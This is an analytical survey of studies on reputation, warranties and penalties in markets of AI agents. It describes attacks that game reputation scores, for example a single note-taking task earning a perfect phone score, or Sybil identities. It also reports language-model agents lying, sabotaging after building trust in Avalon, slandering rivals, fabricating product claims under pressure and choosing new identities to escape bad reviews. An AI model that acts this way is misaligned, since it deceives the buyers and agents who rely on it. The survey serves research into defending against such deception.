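### Borrowing evidence from related skills

A record of verified work avoids some of these problems because it shows what the agent did rather than what someone claims it can do. But few agents have a long record in every skill, so a system may use evidence from one skill to judge an agent's ability in another. *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (Xia and Wang, 2026) studies when this helps and how an attacker can exploit it.

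Their estimator gives agent i a score for skill k:

R(i, k) = Σ_j w_kj n_ij o_ij / Σ_j w_kj n_ij

Here n_ij is the number of tasks agent i has done in skill j, and o_ij is its average result on them, from 0 to 1. The sum covers every skill, including k. The weight w_kj sets how much a task in skill j counts when the system scores skill k. It is 1 for tasks in skill k, β for tasks in related skills, and 0 for tasks in unrelated skills. If β is 0, the system uses no evidence from other skills. If every weight is 1, each agent has a single score for all skills.

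Suppose β is 0.1 and a buyer needs an agent for phone tasks. An established agent has averaged 0.9 on 20 phone tasks and on 20 note-taking tasks. Its note-taking record counts as much as two phone tasks, and its phone score is 0.9.

Borrowing evidence from related skills helps most when agents have different strengths, their abilities in those skills are correlated, and direct evidence is scarce. In a simulation with one recorded task per agent and skill, borrowing reduced routing regret, the competence lost by choosing the wrong agent, from 0.176 to 0.107. The benefit faded as direct evidence accumulated. When abilities in the two skills were unrelated, borrowing with a fixed weight led to worse choices.

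Xia and Wang also looked for a benefit in results from AppWorld, a public test in which agents use simulated apps for phone calls, notes, payments and other tasks. They used the leaderboard results of 14 agents on the same 168 tasks. Picking the best agent for each of seven apps gave an average score of 0.784, compared with 0.743 for the best single agent. On a harder set of 380 tasks, the gain was only 0.01. Even these small gains may be too high, because Xia and Wang picked the best agents and scored them on the same results.

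### The AppWorld attack

An agent with no record in the target skill gets exactly its score from the related skill. Suppose it has done B note-taking tasks with an average result of o, and no phone tasks. Its phone score is

R = βBo / βB = o

β and B cancel out, so one perfect note-taking task gives the agent a phone score of 1, the same score that 100 perfect tasks would give. The agent then ranks above the established agent with 20 phone tasks and a score of 0.9, although nobody has seen it complete a phone task.

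Xia and Wang tested this by adding simulated attackers to the AppWorld results. Agents that did well with notes also tended to do well with phone tasks (correlation 0.86), so a designer could reasonably count one skill towards the other. The attacker had perfect results on notes, no record on phone tasks and no ability to do them. The system sent it the phone tasks, and regret rose from 0 to 0.94.

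The attacker succeeded at every tested value of β from 0.05 up. A whitewashing agent needed at most eight note-taking tasks. Splitting 24 such tasks among up to six Sybil identities also worked, because each identity got the full score.

Attackers with genuine failures on phone tasks did not capture the work at β = 0.1. In the phone example, one failure would lower the score of an attacker with one perfect note-taking task from 1 to 0.09, because the failure counts ten times as much as the success.

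The attack can also mislead an operator into abandoning useful skill-specific scores. Without the attacker, choosing by skill improved results by 0.19 for this pair of skills. When the comparison treated the attacker's perfect note-taking record as evidence of general ability, that gain appeared to be a loss of 0.06.

Attestation would not stop this attack, because the attacker's note-taking results may be real and an honest issuer could sign them. The error comes from the estimator, which adds no uncertainty when an agent has no phone experience at all.

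### Defences and the remaining bypass

Xia and Wang compared several defences against the basic attack:

- Limiting how many note-taking tasks count fails because one is enough.
- Capping the weight of borrowed evidence fails because, without direct evidence, any positive weight cancels out.
- Adaptive pooling borrows only between skills that go together in the data. It fails because note-taking and phone results really do go together among the honest agents.
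- Flagging agents with a perfect related record and no direct record identified every attacker without a false alarm. But regret stayed at 0.94 because the system still sent them the work.
- Refusing to borrow for an agent without direct evidence reduced regret to 0.

An attacker can still get around the successful rule by attempting a phone task and failing, which makes it eligible for borrowing. It must then do enough note-taking tasks to outweigh the failure. In the test, an attacker with one failure needed 64 note-taking tasks to capture the phone work, and 64 were not enough for an attacker with two or more failures.

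Xia and Wang regard this as a heavy burden on the attacker, since the basic attack needs only one task. The total cost could still be small in a market with cheap, automated work. If each note-taking task cost $0.05, 64 of them would cost $3.20. The rule protects best where established agents have high scores, because the attacker then needs a stronger record to overtake them.

The rule also means that an honest, competent agent gets no credit from related skills until it has done at least one task in the new skill, although borrowing credit was supposed to help agents with little evidence.

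Starting every agent with some uncertainty, as the beta formula does, is another possible defence, though Xia and Wang did not test it. If the estimator added one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each record, one perfect note-taking task would give a phone score of only 0.52. The established agent would score 0.87, and the attacker would need more than 55 note-taking tasks to overtake it. A limit on borrowed evidence would then work while leaving honest newcomers some credit.

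All of these results assume that a program can check whether a task succeeded. For work such as translation, buyers often have to rely on ratings, which colluders can fake.

### Keeping skills and standards of proof apart

AgentReputation, by Chishti and colleagues, avoids borrowing between types of work by keeping a separate record, or card, for each type. Each entry includes the result, how it was checked, how strong that method is, the date and any later dispute. Automated code inspection counts as weaker evidence than running tests, which counts as weaker than an expert's attempt to find faults. If a buyer needs a security audit, only the agent's security card counts, and stronger and more recent checks have more weight.

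This separation would block the attack on AppWorld, because notes could never count towards phone tasks. But it would leave new agents with little evidence on each card. In Xia and Wang's simulation with one task per skill, using only direct evidence produced about 65% more regret than borrowing did.

An attacker could still exploit differences within a category. A card for security audits might combine audits of ten-line programs with audits of systems that hold millions of dollars. An agent could build a strong card from easy audits, even if an expert checked each one, because the strength of verification measures how carefully someone checked the work, not how hard the work was. Splitting the card by difficulty would help, but would leave even less evidence on each part.

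The design also ranks methods of checking but doesn't quantify how much stronger one is than another. If an expert review counted as much as ten automated scans, an agent with 300 successful scans would have as much evidence as one with 30 successful reviews. An agent that had learned to satisfy the scanner could then outrank a better auditor. Chishti and colleagues leave open how to measure strength. They suggest choosing verifiers at random to make collusion harder, and creating new test tasks so that agents can't prepare for them. They report no experiments with AgentReputation, which is only a proposal.

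### Independent re-testing

A buyer can rely less on credentials by giving an agent test tasks with known answers. Mittal recommends this but does not test it with real agents. Longer tests are harder to pass by luck. An agent that succeeds on 60% of tasks has about a one-in-six chance of scoring at least 80% on a ten-task test, but well under a 1% chance on a 50-task test. Fifty tasks are affordable if each costs a few cents, but not if each is a security audit that an expert must check. Several buyers could share the cost by hiring a tester, but they would then depend on the tester's honesty.

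Repeated tests can also catch a decline after a model change. AIUC-1 requires technical tests every three months, so an agent can change between tests. Surprise tests would make such changes riskier for the seller if the agent couldn't tell a test from a real job.

Even a thorough test measures ability better than honesty, because a patient cheat will do well on small test tasks too.

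## How accurately do simulated agents judge one another when some of them lie?

Simulated agents usually recognise an agent that lies all the time. They do much worse when a liar flatters the right listeners or tells the truth until others trust it. Most experiments with language-model agents measure only whether a group cooperates or survives, and a group can do both without detecting liars well.

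### How habitual liars come to look honest

Researchers in Germany and Australia built the Reputation Game Simulation, a model of gossip that they summarise in the Max Planck Institute for Astrophysics' *Manipulative communication in humans and machines*. Its agents follow rules of probability and do not use language models. They discuss only how honest each of them is. An agent's honesty is the share of its statements that are honest, and this share is fixed. At the start, no agent knows these values, not even its own. Each tries to work them out while making itself look as honest as possible.

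In *Information and Agreement in the Reputation Game Simulation* (Kainz, Bœhm and colleagues, 2022), each agent keeps two numbers for every agent, including itself. They stand for the honest and dishonest statements it thinks that agent has made. The average of the resulting belief is the beta reputation score. A message also consists of two such numbers, about the agent being discussed.

The listener then estimates how likely the message is to be honest, based on the speaker's reputation, the listener's own beliefs, and how surprising the message is. If the message is honest, the listener should adopt its content and credit the speaker with an honest statement. If it is a lie, the listener should ignore the content and count a dishonest statement against the speaker. Usually the listener can't be sure, so it has to combine the two responses.

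A simplified example shows how this helps a liar. Suppose Red has three honest and three dishonest statements on record with Cyan, for a score of 0.50. Red praises itself in a message worth ten honest statements, and Cyan sees only a 40% chance that the message is honest. If it is, Red's record gains those ten plus one for the message itself, making 14 honest and 3 dishonest, for a score of 0.79. If it isn't, the record becomes 3 honest and 4 dishonest, for a score of 0.44. The average of the two scores, weighted by their chances, is 0.58. Red's score rises even though Cyan thinks Red was probably lying, because an honest message would add eleven honest statements to the record, while a lie would add only one dishonest statement.

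Limited memory makes the gain hard to undo. After each conversation, an agent compresses what it has learned back into two numbers and forgets the rest. If Cyan later catches Red in an obvious lie, it can't remove the earlier boast's effect on its scores. *Simulating Reputation Dynamics and Their Manipulation* (2023) traces the agents' vulnerability to deception partly to this loss of information. An AI agent that kept every message could recalculate its scores, but it would first have to notice the lie.

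Ordinary agents in the simulation lie now and then, to make themselves and their friends look better and their enemies look worse. The researchers also tested special strategies in groups of three, with one very honest agent, one fairly honest agent and one that always lied. Two strategies often made the habitual liar look honest:

- Flattery worked reliably, especially when the liar flattered the less honest agents. An agent treats those who speak well of it as friends, and it lies in their favour. An agent that lies often therefore does the flatterer more good than an honest one.
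- Self-praise was riskier but sometimes worked extremely well. It worked best on listeners with a high reputation, because others believed them when they repeated the praise. In a considerable number of runs, the liar ended up with a very high reputation and even rated itself as honest, because so many others did.

In many runs with three ordinary agents, the others considered the most honest agent quite dishonest, because its true statements differed so much from what they already believed. An agent that doubts surprising messages has some protection against wild lies, but it also doubts the first accurate warning about a popular cheat.

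In simulations with 50 ordinary agents, Kainz and colleagues found that the mechanisms that led agents to agree with others were quite different from those that made them well informed. Agreement among agents is therefore weak evidence that they are right. The simulations show how errors of judgment can arise, but not how often language-model agents make them, because the simulations' rules imitate human psychology.

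### Reputation and cooperation among language models

A reputation system can make language-model agents cooperate much more. In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested their system, RepuNet, on 20 agents that used GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model. Some agents were told to put themselves first, and others to be cooperative. After each encounter, an agent wrote an assessment of its partner, gave the partner a score from −1 to 1, and decided whether to stay in contact. It could also gossip about the partner to a third agent.

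The agents faced three separate tests. In the first, the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players gains by cheating, but both do worse if both cheat. In the second, agents chose whether to join a voluntary energy-saving programme. In the third, one agent invested money with another that had promised to share the proceeds. The table shows the cooperation rate over the last five rounds, averaged over five runs.

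| Agents had | Prisoner's Dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputation without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip without reputation | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Agents that cooperated more had clearly higher reputations, so the scores were at least roughly accurate. Gossip could be false, and listeners rated its credibility, but the experiment did not test gaming because no agent was told to spread lies or collude. Gossip raised cooperation by only two to four percentage points. The agents could rely mostly on their own experience because there were only 19 potential partners.

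In the energy-saving test, about 90% of the gossip was positive, which Ren and colleagues contrast with human gossip. But most agents did join the programme, so much of the praise may have been true.

*Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (2026) studied five language-model agents over 188 games of Avalon. In this game, some players secretly belong to an evil side and try to sabotage the group's missions, which gives them a reason to lie. Under the standard rules, most evil players know one another, so they can collude. After each game, the agents wrote down observations about one another and kept them for later games. These notes could be wrong because the agents could lie during play.

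Evil players built trust by letting early missions succeed, then sabotaged later ones, in 75% of games when the models used high reasoning effort and 36% when they used low effort. More capable agents may therefore use this strategy more often. The study provides less evidence about how well a reputation exposes liars, because the game assigns roles at random each time. A player that lied in the last game may have no reason to lie in the next one, so an accurate memory of its lies can mislead the others.

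### Picking the reliable peer out of four

*Epistemic Context Learning* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) directly measured how often a model identifies the agent it should trust. The model answers a multiple-choice question with the help of four peers. It sees their answers to that question and to five earlier ones. In the adversarial version, one peer is always right and the other three always give plausible wrong answers. Before answering, the model names the peer it considers most reliable. Picking a peer at random would be right 25% of the time.

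The table shows how often each model picked the reliable peer when it saw only the peers' answers. Also showing the models their peers' reasoning changed these figures by at most five percentage points. The researchers trained the two small Qwen models for this task but not the other three models.

| Model | General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-4B | 97% | 52.5% |
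| Qwen 3-8B | 87% | 40% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 93% | 85% |
| GPT-5 mini | 99% | 90% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98% | 92.5% |

The history didn't mark which earlier answers were correct, so the model had to work that out itself. This probably explains why the small models did so much worse on the science questions. A buyer of specialised work may likewise be unable to tell whether its past suppliers did a good job. The science test had only 40 questions, so a rate of 40% means 16 correct choices, compared with about 10 by guessing.

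The liars were unusually easy to catch because they were wrong every time. If each of the three had lied on only one question in ten, each would have had a 59% chance of a perfect record over five questions. Even a judge that could check every past answer, and chose at random among peers with perfect records, would then have picked the honest peer only about 41% of the time.

Identifying the reliable peer helps a model only if it uses that knowledge, and some models didn't. In an earlier test with two peers, Zhou and colleagues trained small models by rewarding correct answers. They then had the peer with the good record give wrong answers and the peer with the bad record give correct ones. One model's accuracy on mathematics problems fell only from 86.5% to 81.1%, which suggests that it had mostly ignored the records and judged the peers' arguments. When both peers gave wrong answers, its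 accuracy fell to 48.7%, well below the 64.9% achieved by a version trained to work alone.

They split the task into two steps. The model first sees only the history and writes an assessment of each peer, then sees the new question with that assessment. This makes it harder for the model to ignore the records, but also makes it more vulnerable to a trusted peer that turns dishonest. The table shows accuracy on the general knowledge questions.

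| Model | Working alone | Trusted peer is right | Trusted peer turns wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.6% | 96.7% | 46.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 80.0% | 85.6% | 81.1% |

Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy rose by about 11 percentage points with a trustworthy peer and fell by about 39 when that peer began giving wrong answers. At these rates, using the records improves accuracy overall only if the trusted peer answers fewer than about 22% of questions wrong. GPT-5 mini gained less from its trusted peer, but when that peer began giving wrong answers, it did no worse than when working alone. Zhou and colleagues suggest that it relied more on its own checks.

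### Trust weights and a liar that never gives way

In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026), Abedini, Mavali and colleagues examined how one liar can mislead a group. Agents in groups of four to eight answered a question separately, then discussed it for ten rounds and revised their answers. One attacker was told to defend a wrong answer whatever the others said. The questions tested common sense and the choice of software tools.

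The researchers describe the discussion with a formula from sociology, the Friedkin-Johnsen model:

new belief = γ × first belief + (1 − γ) × [α × current belief + (1 − α) × weighted average of the others' beliefs]

Here γ measures how strongly an agent holds on to its first belief, and α measures how much of its current belief it keeps each round. The weights in the average represent how much it trusts each of the other agents. The agents didn't use the formula, but it explained between 85% and 98% of the variation in the beliefs they reported.

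Suppose five honest agents are certain of the right answer and the attacker is certain of a wrong one. If γ = 0, α = 0.5 and everyone trusts all the others equally, the honest agents move a tenth of the way towards the attacker's answer each round. Their belief in the wrong answer reaches 65% after ten rounds and eventually approaches 100%, because they keep compromising and the attacker doesn't. If they reduced the attacker's trust weight from one-fifth to one-fiftieth, their belief in the wrong answer would be only about 10% after ten rounds. Raising γ to 0.2 instead would keep that belief below 29% however many rounds they ran, but would also make honest agents slower to correct their own mistakes.

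Abedini and colleagues measured the share of honest agents that began with the right answer and ended with a wrong one. They counted only questions that the group answered correctly without an attacker. In groups of six, that share was 65% when all messages passed through the attacker, 33% when every agent could talk to every other, and 24% when the attacker could talk only to a central agent.

The researchers then added trust weights. The system's owner tests the agents on questions with known answers, shows each agent's weight beside its messages, and tells the agents to follow the most trusted ones. One method sets the weights using ten warm-up questions before the discussions and never changes them. An agent's weight is the square of its accuracy, so 80% accuracy gives a weight of 0.64. Another starts every agent at 0.5 and updates the weights on a random fifth of the real questions.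 The table shows how often the attacker succeeded.

| Attacker and defence | Ministral 3 14B | Qwen3 235B | GPT-5 mini | GPT-OSS 120B | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always lies, no trust weights | 49% | 22% | 19% | 9% | 10% |
| Always lies, random checks | 35% | 5% | 2% | 2% | 16% |
| Always lies, warm-up | 21% | 3% | 2% | 2% | 5% |
| Honest in warm-up, warm-up only | 78% | 61% | 83% | 95% | 46% |
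| Honest in warm-up, warm-up and random checks | 36% | 8% | 35% | 15% | 17% |

Trust weights helped against an attacker that always lied in every case except random checks with MiniMax. But an attacker that answered the warm-up questions honestly did far more damage than it could have in a group without trust weights. With GPT-OSS, its success rate rose from 9% to 95%, because the other agents were told to believe whoever had the best record.

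Random checks after the warm-up undid most of the damage, and Abedini and colleagues call them an effective countermeasure. But with three of the five models, the group was still worse off than it would have been without any trust weights. The test makes the attack easier by assuming that the attacker knows when the warm-up ends, but harder by giving the attacker no accomplices and assuming that the owner knows the right answers.

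### Saboteurs in a marketplace

Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, tested reputation in a simulated market with 18 agents, all using the model DeepSeek-V3. Each agent produced one of three goods and needed the other two, so it had to barter. An agent could take a partner's goods and deliver nothing. The market ran for 200 rounds. From round 51, the researchers added saboteurs that always cheated, until they made up 16 of the 34 agents.

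In one version, everyone could see each agent's reputation score, which started at 1. After each deal, the new score was 90% of the old one, plus 0.1 if the deal succeeded. The average honest agent gained 1,105 points over the run with these scores and 1,209 without them.

The saboteurs don't explain most of this difference. The market with scores was already behind in the first 50 rounds, before any saboteurs arrived, with 283 points to 318 for the market without scores. From the first 50 rounds to the last 50, gains fell by about 10% with scores and 11% without. Ng and Shen ran each version only once, so the whole difference could be due to chance.

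The scores may also have added little to what agents already knew, because in both versions agents could see their complete history with each partner and broadcast warnings. A new saboteur also started with a perfect score, which fell below 0.5 only after it had cheated seven times. Going by score alone, it looked as good as the most reliable trader, though agents could see how many deals it had completed.

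Honest agents scored highest (1,556 points) when they could ask a neutral mediator to carry out a trade for both sides, which made cheating impossible. Ng and Shen then tried to break this version with saboteurs that also ran on DeepSeek-V3. They wrote six successive sets of instructions for them, learning from each failure.

General accusations achieved little, because honest agents could check them against a public record of trades. The strongest attack began with a real trade and added a claim about motives that nobody could check, such as that a partner was saving its best prices for someone else. The saboteurs sent 1,099 such messages, along with 766 trade offers designed to waste honest agents' time and goods. In the first 50 rounds of the attack, trades between honest agents fell by 28.5%, from 1,912 to 1,367. Over the whole run, honest agents gained 13.3% less than against the simple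 saboteurs.

The size of that loss is uncertain, again because each attack ran only once. The first set of instructions appeared to increase honest agents' gains by 14%, which Ng and Shen attribute to the extra trade the saboteurs brought. Still, the drop in trade suggests that slander can work even when every trade is on record, because the record shows agents' actions but not their motives.

The saboteurs shared instructions, but none of the six attacks depended on them praising one another. Ng and Shen also didn't test these attacks on the market that relied on reputation scores. The simulator calculated those scores from the real outcome of every deal, which few operators of real markets can see, so false reports couldn't have changed the scores directly.

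### An accurate memory of who told the truth

*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) describes a game with 20 agents, all using GPT-5 mini, that lasts up to 40 turns. The agents build industry and weapons and can attack their neighbours. Their activities use up a shared resource, and if it runs out, everyone loses. Agents can announce whom they plan to attack next, and the announcement may be false. In some runs, each agent could see a record, which nobody could falsify, of how often its neighbours' past announcements had matched their actions.

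This record reduced the share of runs in which the resource ran out from 13% to zero. More of the resource also remained at the end, although the number of attacks hardly changed.

| | Resource left | Agents surviving |
|---|---|---|
| No record, no permission to lie | 40% | 26% |
| Record, no permission to lie | 54% | 32% |
| No record, explicit permission to lie | 46% | 40% |
| Record, explicit permission to lie | 61% | 47% |

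An accurate record of who had lied seems to have helped the group, raising the survival rate in the table by six or seven percentage points. But telling agents that they were allowed to lie raised it by about 14 points, even though this didn't tell them who was lying. Group results such as survival are therefore a poor measure of how well agents detect liars.

Agents in the game could not gossip or vouch for one another, so the game tested how useful an accurate record is, but not how hard it is to keep one accurate. Some of the language-model agents made false announcements even when nobody had told them they could. Explicit permission mainly led to more bluffs and diversions, such as announcing an attack on one neighbour and then attacking another.

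### Why real liars may be harder to catch

Of the experiments with language-model agents, only the Avalon study includes both false reports and cooperation among liars.

| Study | Possible liars | Can false reports change a reputation? | Do liars work together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | Self-interested agents in a group of 20 | Yes, through gossip | Not by design |
| *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* | Evil players in groups of five | Yes, through players' statements | Yes, under the standard rules |
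| Zhou and colleagues | Three of four peers | No | No |
| Abedini and colleagues | One agent in a group of four to eight | No | No |
| Ng and Shen | Up to 16 of 34 agents | Not the published score | They share instructions |
| Bhandary and colleagues | Any of 20 agents | No | Not by design |

Several of the experiments also told the liars how to lie. An agent ordered to defend a wrong answer in every round gives the others plenty of evidence against it. Instructions can also make liars too weak. Honest agents lost 4.3% to Ng and Shen's saboteurs under the second set of instructions and 13.3% under the sixth, although the same model played the saboteurs. Ng and Shen used what they learned from each run to revise the instructions. An attacker that tested its own tactics, as in the automated searches by Güneş and colleagues, might find a stronger attack.

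Honest agents judge others more accurately in small simulated groups than they would in a large market. In a group of 20, an agent can soon deal with everyone and remember how each one behaved. In a market of 10,000, an agent that has dealt with 100 partners has first-hand knowledge of only 1% of the others and has to rely on reports for the rest. Results from small groups are also a poor guide to false alarms in a large market where cheats are rare.

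The choice of model also matters more in some experiments than in others. RepuNet raised cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma to between 93% and 95% with each of three models. In *When Agents Lie* (2026), the behavior of groups of identical agents varied widely by model. In a game where the least cooperative member limits everyone's reward, groups using Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 5.0 points, those using Llama 4 Maverick 2.4, and those using GPT-5.2 0.6. In a game where one member has to volunteer at a personal loss, the Claude groups had the lowest average of the three. A market that mixes many models could behave differently from all of these groups, and a cheat could look for the models that are easiest to fool.

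## Do penalties, stakes and warranties keep agents honest where ratings fail?

Penalties, stakes and warranties can keep agents honest if someone can reliably establish that a claim was false and the liar then loses more than it gained. Nobody then has to work out which agents are dishonest, because lying is unprofitable for all of them. A stake can deter sellers that a bad rating would barely hurt, such as those that are new, about to leave or planning to return under another name. The experiments so far are encouraging, but most assume that whoever judges the claims never makes a mistake.

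### When a false claim stops paying

A warranty attaches a stake to a single claim. Lei and colleagues tested warranties in TruthMarketTwin, a simulated market in which only the seller knows a product's quality before the sale. A high-quality product costs $4 to make, sells for $8 and is worth $12 to the buyer. A low-quality product costs $2, sells for $3 and is worth $4. The price depends on the quality the seller advertises, so on each sale

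profit = price of advertised quality − cost of true quality − stake lost

An honest high-quality sale earns the seller $4. Passing off a low-quality product as high-quality earns $6 and leaves the buyer $4 worse off. A seller that offers a warranty stakes $8, and a misled buyer can pay $1 to challenge the claim and collect the stake. The seller then loses $2 on the sale, and the buyer ends up $3 better off.

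If buyers successfully challenge a share p of false claims, a lie earns 6 − 8p on average.

| Share of lies successfully challenged | Average profit from a lie | Profit from an honest sale |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $6.00 | $4.00 |
| 10% | $5.20 | $4.00 |
| 25% | $4.00 | $4.00 |
| 50% | $2.00 | $4.00 |
| 100% | −$2.00 | $4.00 |

Lying becomes unprofitable when buyers successfully challenge more than a quarter of false claims. In general, the share of false claims successfully challenged, multiplied by the stake, must exceed what the seller saves by delivering the cheaper product, which here is $2.

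A dishonest seller can avoid the risk by not offering a warranty, and still earns $6 from the lie if somebody buys the product. Warranties therefore work only if buyers are wary of products that are claimed to be high quality but have no warranty. If buyers refuse those products, honest sellers have a good reason to offer warranties, because they get their stakes back.

### Results with language-model buyers and sellers

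Lei and colleagues ran the market for ten rounds with ten sellers and ten buyers, all using GPT-4o. The table shows averages over five runs.

| | Ratings only | Ratings and warranties |
|---|---|---|
| Products sold | 357 | 462 |
| Low-quality products sold as high-quality | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| Share of all sales | 12.8% | 3.0% |
| Honest high-quality sales | 216 | 365 |
| Sellers' total profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
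| Buyers' total gain | $776 | $1,485 |

Both sides did better with warranties because sellers offered many more high-quality products, which create the largest gains from trade.

It is less clear why the sellers became more honest. The reported totals include no lost stakes. The 14 false sales earned $84, or exactly $6 each, which is the profit from an unchallenged lie. Buyers also bought every product on offer, so a seller could have lied without a warranty and still sold everything. The sellers may have expected more careful buyers, or responded to the market rules in their instructions, which described the penalty for misleading claims.

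The sellers were also far more honest than expected from their incentives. Each could spend $18 per round on production. Under ratings alone, a seller could make the most money by producing nine low-quality products and selling them all as high-quality, for a profit of $54, compared with $16 from four honest high-quality sales. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about sellers that pursue only profit.

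The amount of lying also varied a lot between experiments. In another set of runs with ratings only, sellers listed an average of 132 falsely described products per run, or 26% of all listings. Lei and colleagues interviewed the sellers every round in these runs. When asked to imagine that the market was about to close, every seller chose to switch to low quality. In 63% of interviews, sellers chose to take a new identity to escape bad reviews. The questions may have encouraged such answers, since the one about new identities included a statement that the sellers had already committed fraud.

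### Sellers under financial pressure

Lei and colleagues then posted bad news in a channel where sellers could talk to one another. In separate messages, they wrote that platform costs had risen to between 50% and 65% of revenue, that competitors had cut prices by 18% to 25%, and that a loan payment of $8,400 was due within a week. The table shows the average number of false sales per run.

| Message to sellers | Ratings only | Ratings and warranties |
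|---|---|---|
| Higher platform fees | 7.4 | 0.0 |
| Price war | 9.8 | 8.0 |
| Loan payment due | 9.6 | 1.0 |

Warranties almost eliminated lying in two scenarios but made little difference in the price war. Lei and colleagues suggest that a warranty is weakest when pressure reduces profit margins. But the messages about the price war didn't change prices or costs in the simulation, so the sellers were reacting to the description of a price war rather than to lower margins.

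The effect of pressure itself is also uncertain. With ratings only, there were far fewer false sales under pressure than the 45.8 in the market without it. But sellers in the market without pressure couldn't talk to one another, and no run let sellers talk without bad news, so talking may have reduced lying for reasons unrelated to the pressure.

### The experiment with human buyers

TruthMarketTwin follows an earlier experiment by Mehta, Nichols and colleagues (2025) with 250 human participants and about 5,000 rounds of sales. *Market Design Interventions for Safer Agentic AI* reports that automated sellers in the experiment deceived buyers and that staked claims limited this deception.

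A working paper, *Truth Warrants Increase Economic Value and Accelerate Product Sales in Digital Marketplaces* (2025), describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. Half of the participants bought in a market with only ratings, and half in one where sellers could also offer warranties. Sellers could drop a bad reputation for free by changing their brand name.

The payoffs were less favourable to honesty than in TruthMarketTwin. An honest seller earned $4 on a high-quality product, or $6 with a warranty, which raised the price by $2. A dishonest seller earned $8 without a warranty and $10 with one if nobody challenged the lie. If somebody did, the seller lost its $8 stake but still made $2. With a warranty, honesty therefore paid better than lying only if buyers challenged more than half of the lies, twice the share required in TruthMarketTwin.

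Human buyers responded to warranties. Products with a warranty sold about 0.31 more units per round, and their sellers made a first sale 3.3 rounds sooner in a seven-round game. This suggests that warranties can help newcomers, who have no ratings to show. The working paper also describes warranties as nearly twice as effective as reputation, because one more point of net rating was associated with only 0.16 more sales. That comparison is weak because a seller can collect many rating points, while a warranty is either present or absent.

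The researchers had planned for a jury of users to judge the challenges, but in the experiment a program that knew each product's true quality judged them. TruthMarketTwin also upheld every justified challenge. Neither study tested a judge that could make mistakes.

### A penalty based only on complaints

A platform often can't check whether a product is organic or waterproof, and sees only how many buyers complain. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, designed a penalty for this situation and tested it on language-model sellers writing listings for products from real catalogues. Each seller received some of a product's true features and its rivals' listings, and could add further claims. A claim counted as fabricated if the full catalogue record didn't support it.

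Sellers that were told to be honest but faced competitive pressure still fabricated in 63% to 80% of listings, depending on the model and the kind of pressure. Rewording the instruction helped mainly when it warned of a penalty, and then only with two of the four models. But one of the pressure messages also told sellers to ignore "generic disclaimers", so some sellers may have followed the instruction that seemed more important.

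The penalty, called CARP, lowers a seller's reputation r, which runs from 0 to 1, by

penalty = c(1 + λr) max(0, D − τ)

D is the share of buyers who complain, τ is the complaint rate the platform forgives, c sets the penalty's overall severity, and λ sets how much more severe it is for trusted sellers. Reputation recovers gradually between penalties.

The platform forgives some complaints because satisfied buyers sometimes complain by mistake. In the tests, about 5% did so and the allowance τ was 7.5%, so an honest seller normally paid no penalty. A platform can estimate the rate of mistaken complaints from the sellers with the fewest complaints. This works best when nearly honest sellers are the largest group, which may not be true where fabrication is as common as it was in these tests.

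The penalty is harsher for trusted sellers because buyers check their claims less closely, so the same lie draws fewer complaints. Yang and colleagues set λ at about 3.6, which assumes that a misled buyer is 4.6 times as likely to complain about a seller with no reputation as about one with a perfect reputation. If c is 1 and 17.5% of buyers complain, a seller with no reputation faces a penalty of 0.1, and one with a perfect reputation loses 0.46, or more than two stars out of five. The platform can't measure this difference in complaints from its own data, so λ rests on an assumption.

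Yang and colleagues compared CARP with five other penalties, including the beta reputation score. They scored each penalty by adding the share of buyers misled to the share of sales honest sellers lost. CARP had the lowest total with all four models. It was also the only penalty under which honest sellers lost no sales.

| Penalty | Share of sales an honest seller kept |
|---|---|
| CARP | 100% |
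| Beta reputation, and two methods that track changes in complaints | 96% |
| Constant penalty | 91% |
| CARP without forgiven complaints | 89% |

### Self-interest or obedience?

A penalty can protect buyers by reducing a liar's sales even if the liar never changes its behaviour. To test whether sellers would also become honest to protect their own sales, Yang and colleagues added SPARC, a short note that appears in a seller's instructions only after its reputation has fallen. The note says the seller's last change is hurting sales and should be reversed, but doesn't mention honesty or fabrication. In one version the note disappears when the reputation recovers, and in the other it stays.

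Sellers in the comparison group could lie without penalty because their reputation stayed high whatever they claimed. They therefore never received the note, and their instructions were the same as those of an ordinary competitive seller. If sellers lied in this group but stopped when lying reduced their sales, they couldn't merely be obeying an order to be honest. Two further groups received a neutral note about reviewing their work whenever SPARC's note would have appeared. Only one of these two groups faced the penalty.

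With the neutral note, sellers fabricated about as much under the penalty as without it. Adding the permanent SPARC note reduced fabrication by 57 and 62 percentage points in the two models that fabricated most, and by 17 and 34 points in the others. When the note was temporary, sellers started fabricating again as their reputations recovered.

Yang and colleagues interpret this as self-interested honesty. The experiment rules out obedience to an honesty instruction, but the seller may have been following the order in the note to reverse its last change. Giving the same note to a group that had not lost any reputation would have helped to separate the two explanations.

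SPARC also needs the seller's cooperation, because the note has to be included in the agent's instructions. A platform could send the note with every penalty notice, but a dishonest owner could filter it out. Owners who want more sales might write their own reminders, which could teach an agent to stop lying or to lie in ways that draw fewer complaints.

### Gaming the forgiven complaints

A seller that knows some complaints carry no penalty can try to lie just enough to stay below the limit. Yang and colleagues told language-model sellers to do this without telling them the limit. The sellers far exceeded it, with fabrication rates of 47% to 77%, and lost their reputations, but they still misled 24% to 35% of buyers. The beta score did about as well as CARP in this test. A method that acts only when accumulated complaints cross a threshold did worse, with 52% to 71% of buyers misled.

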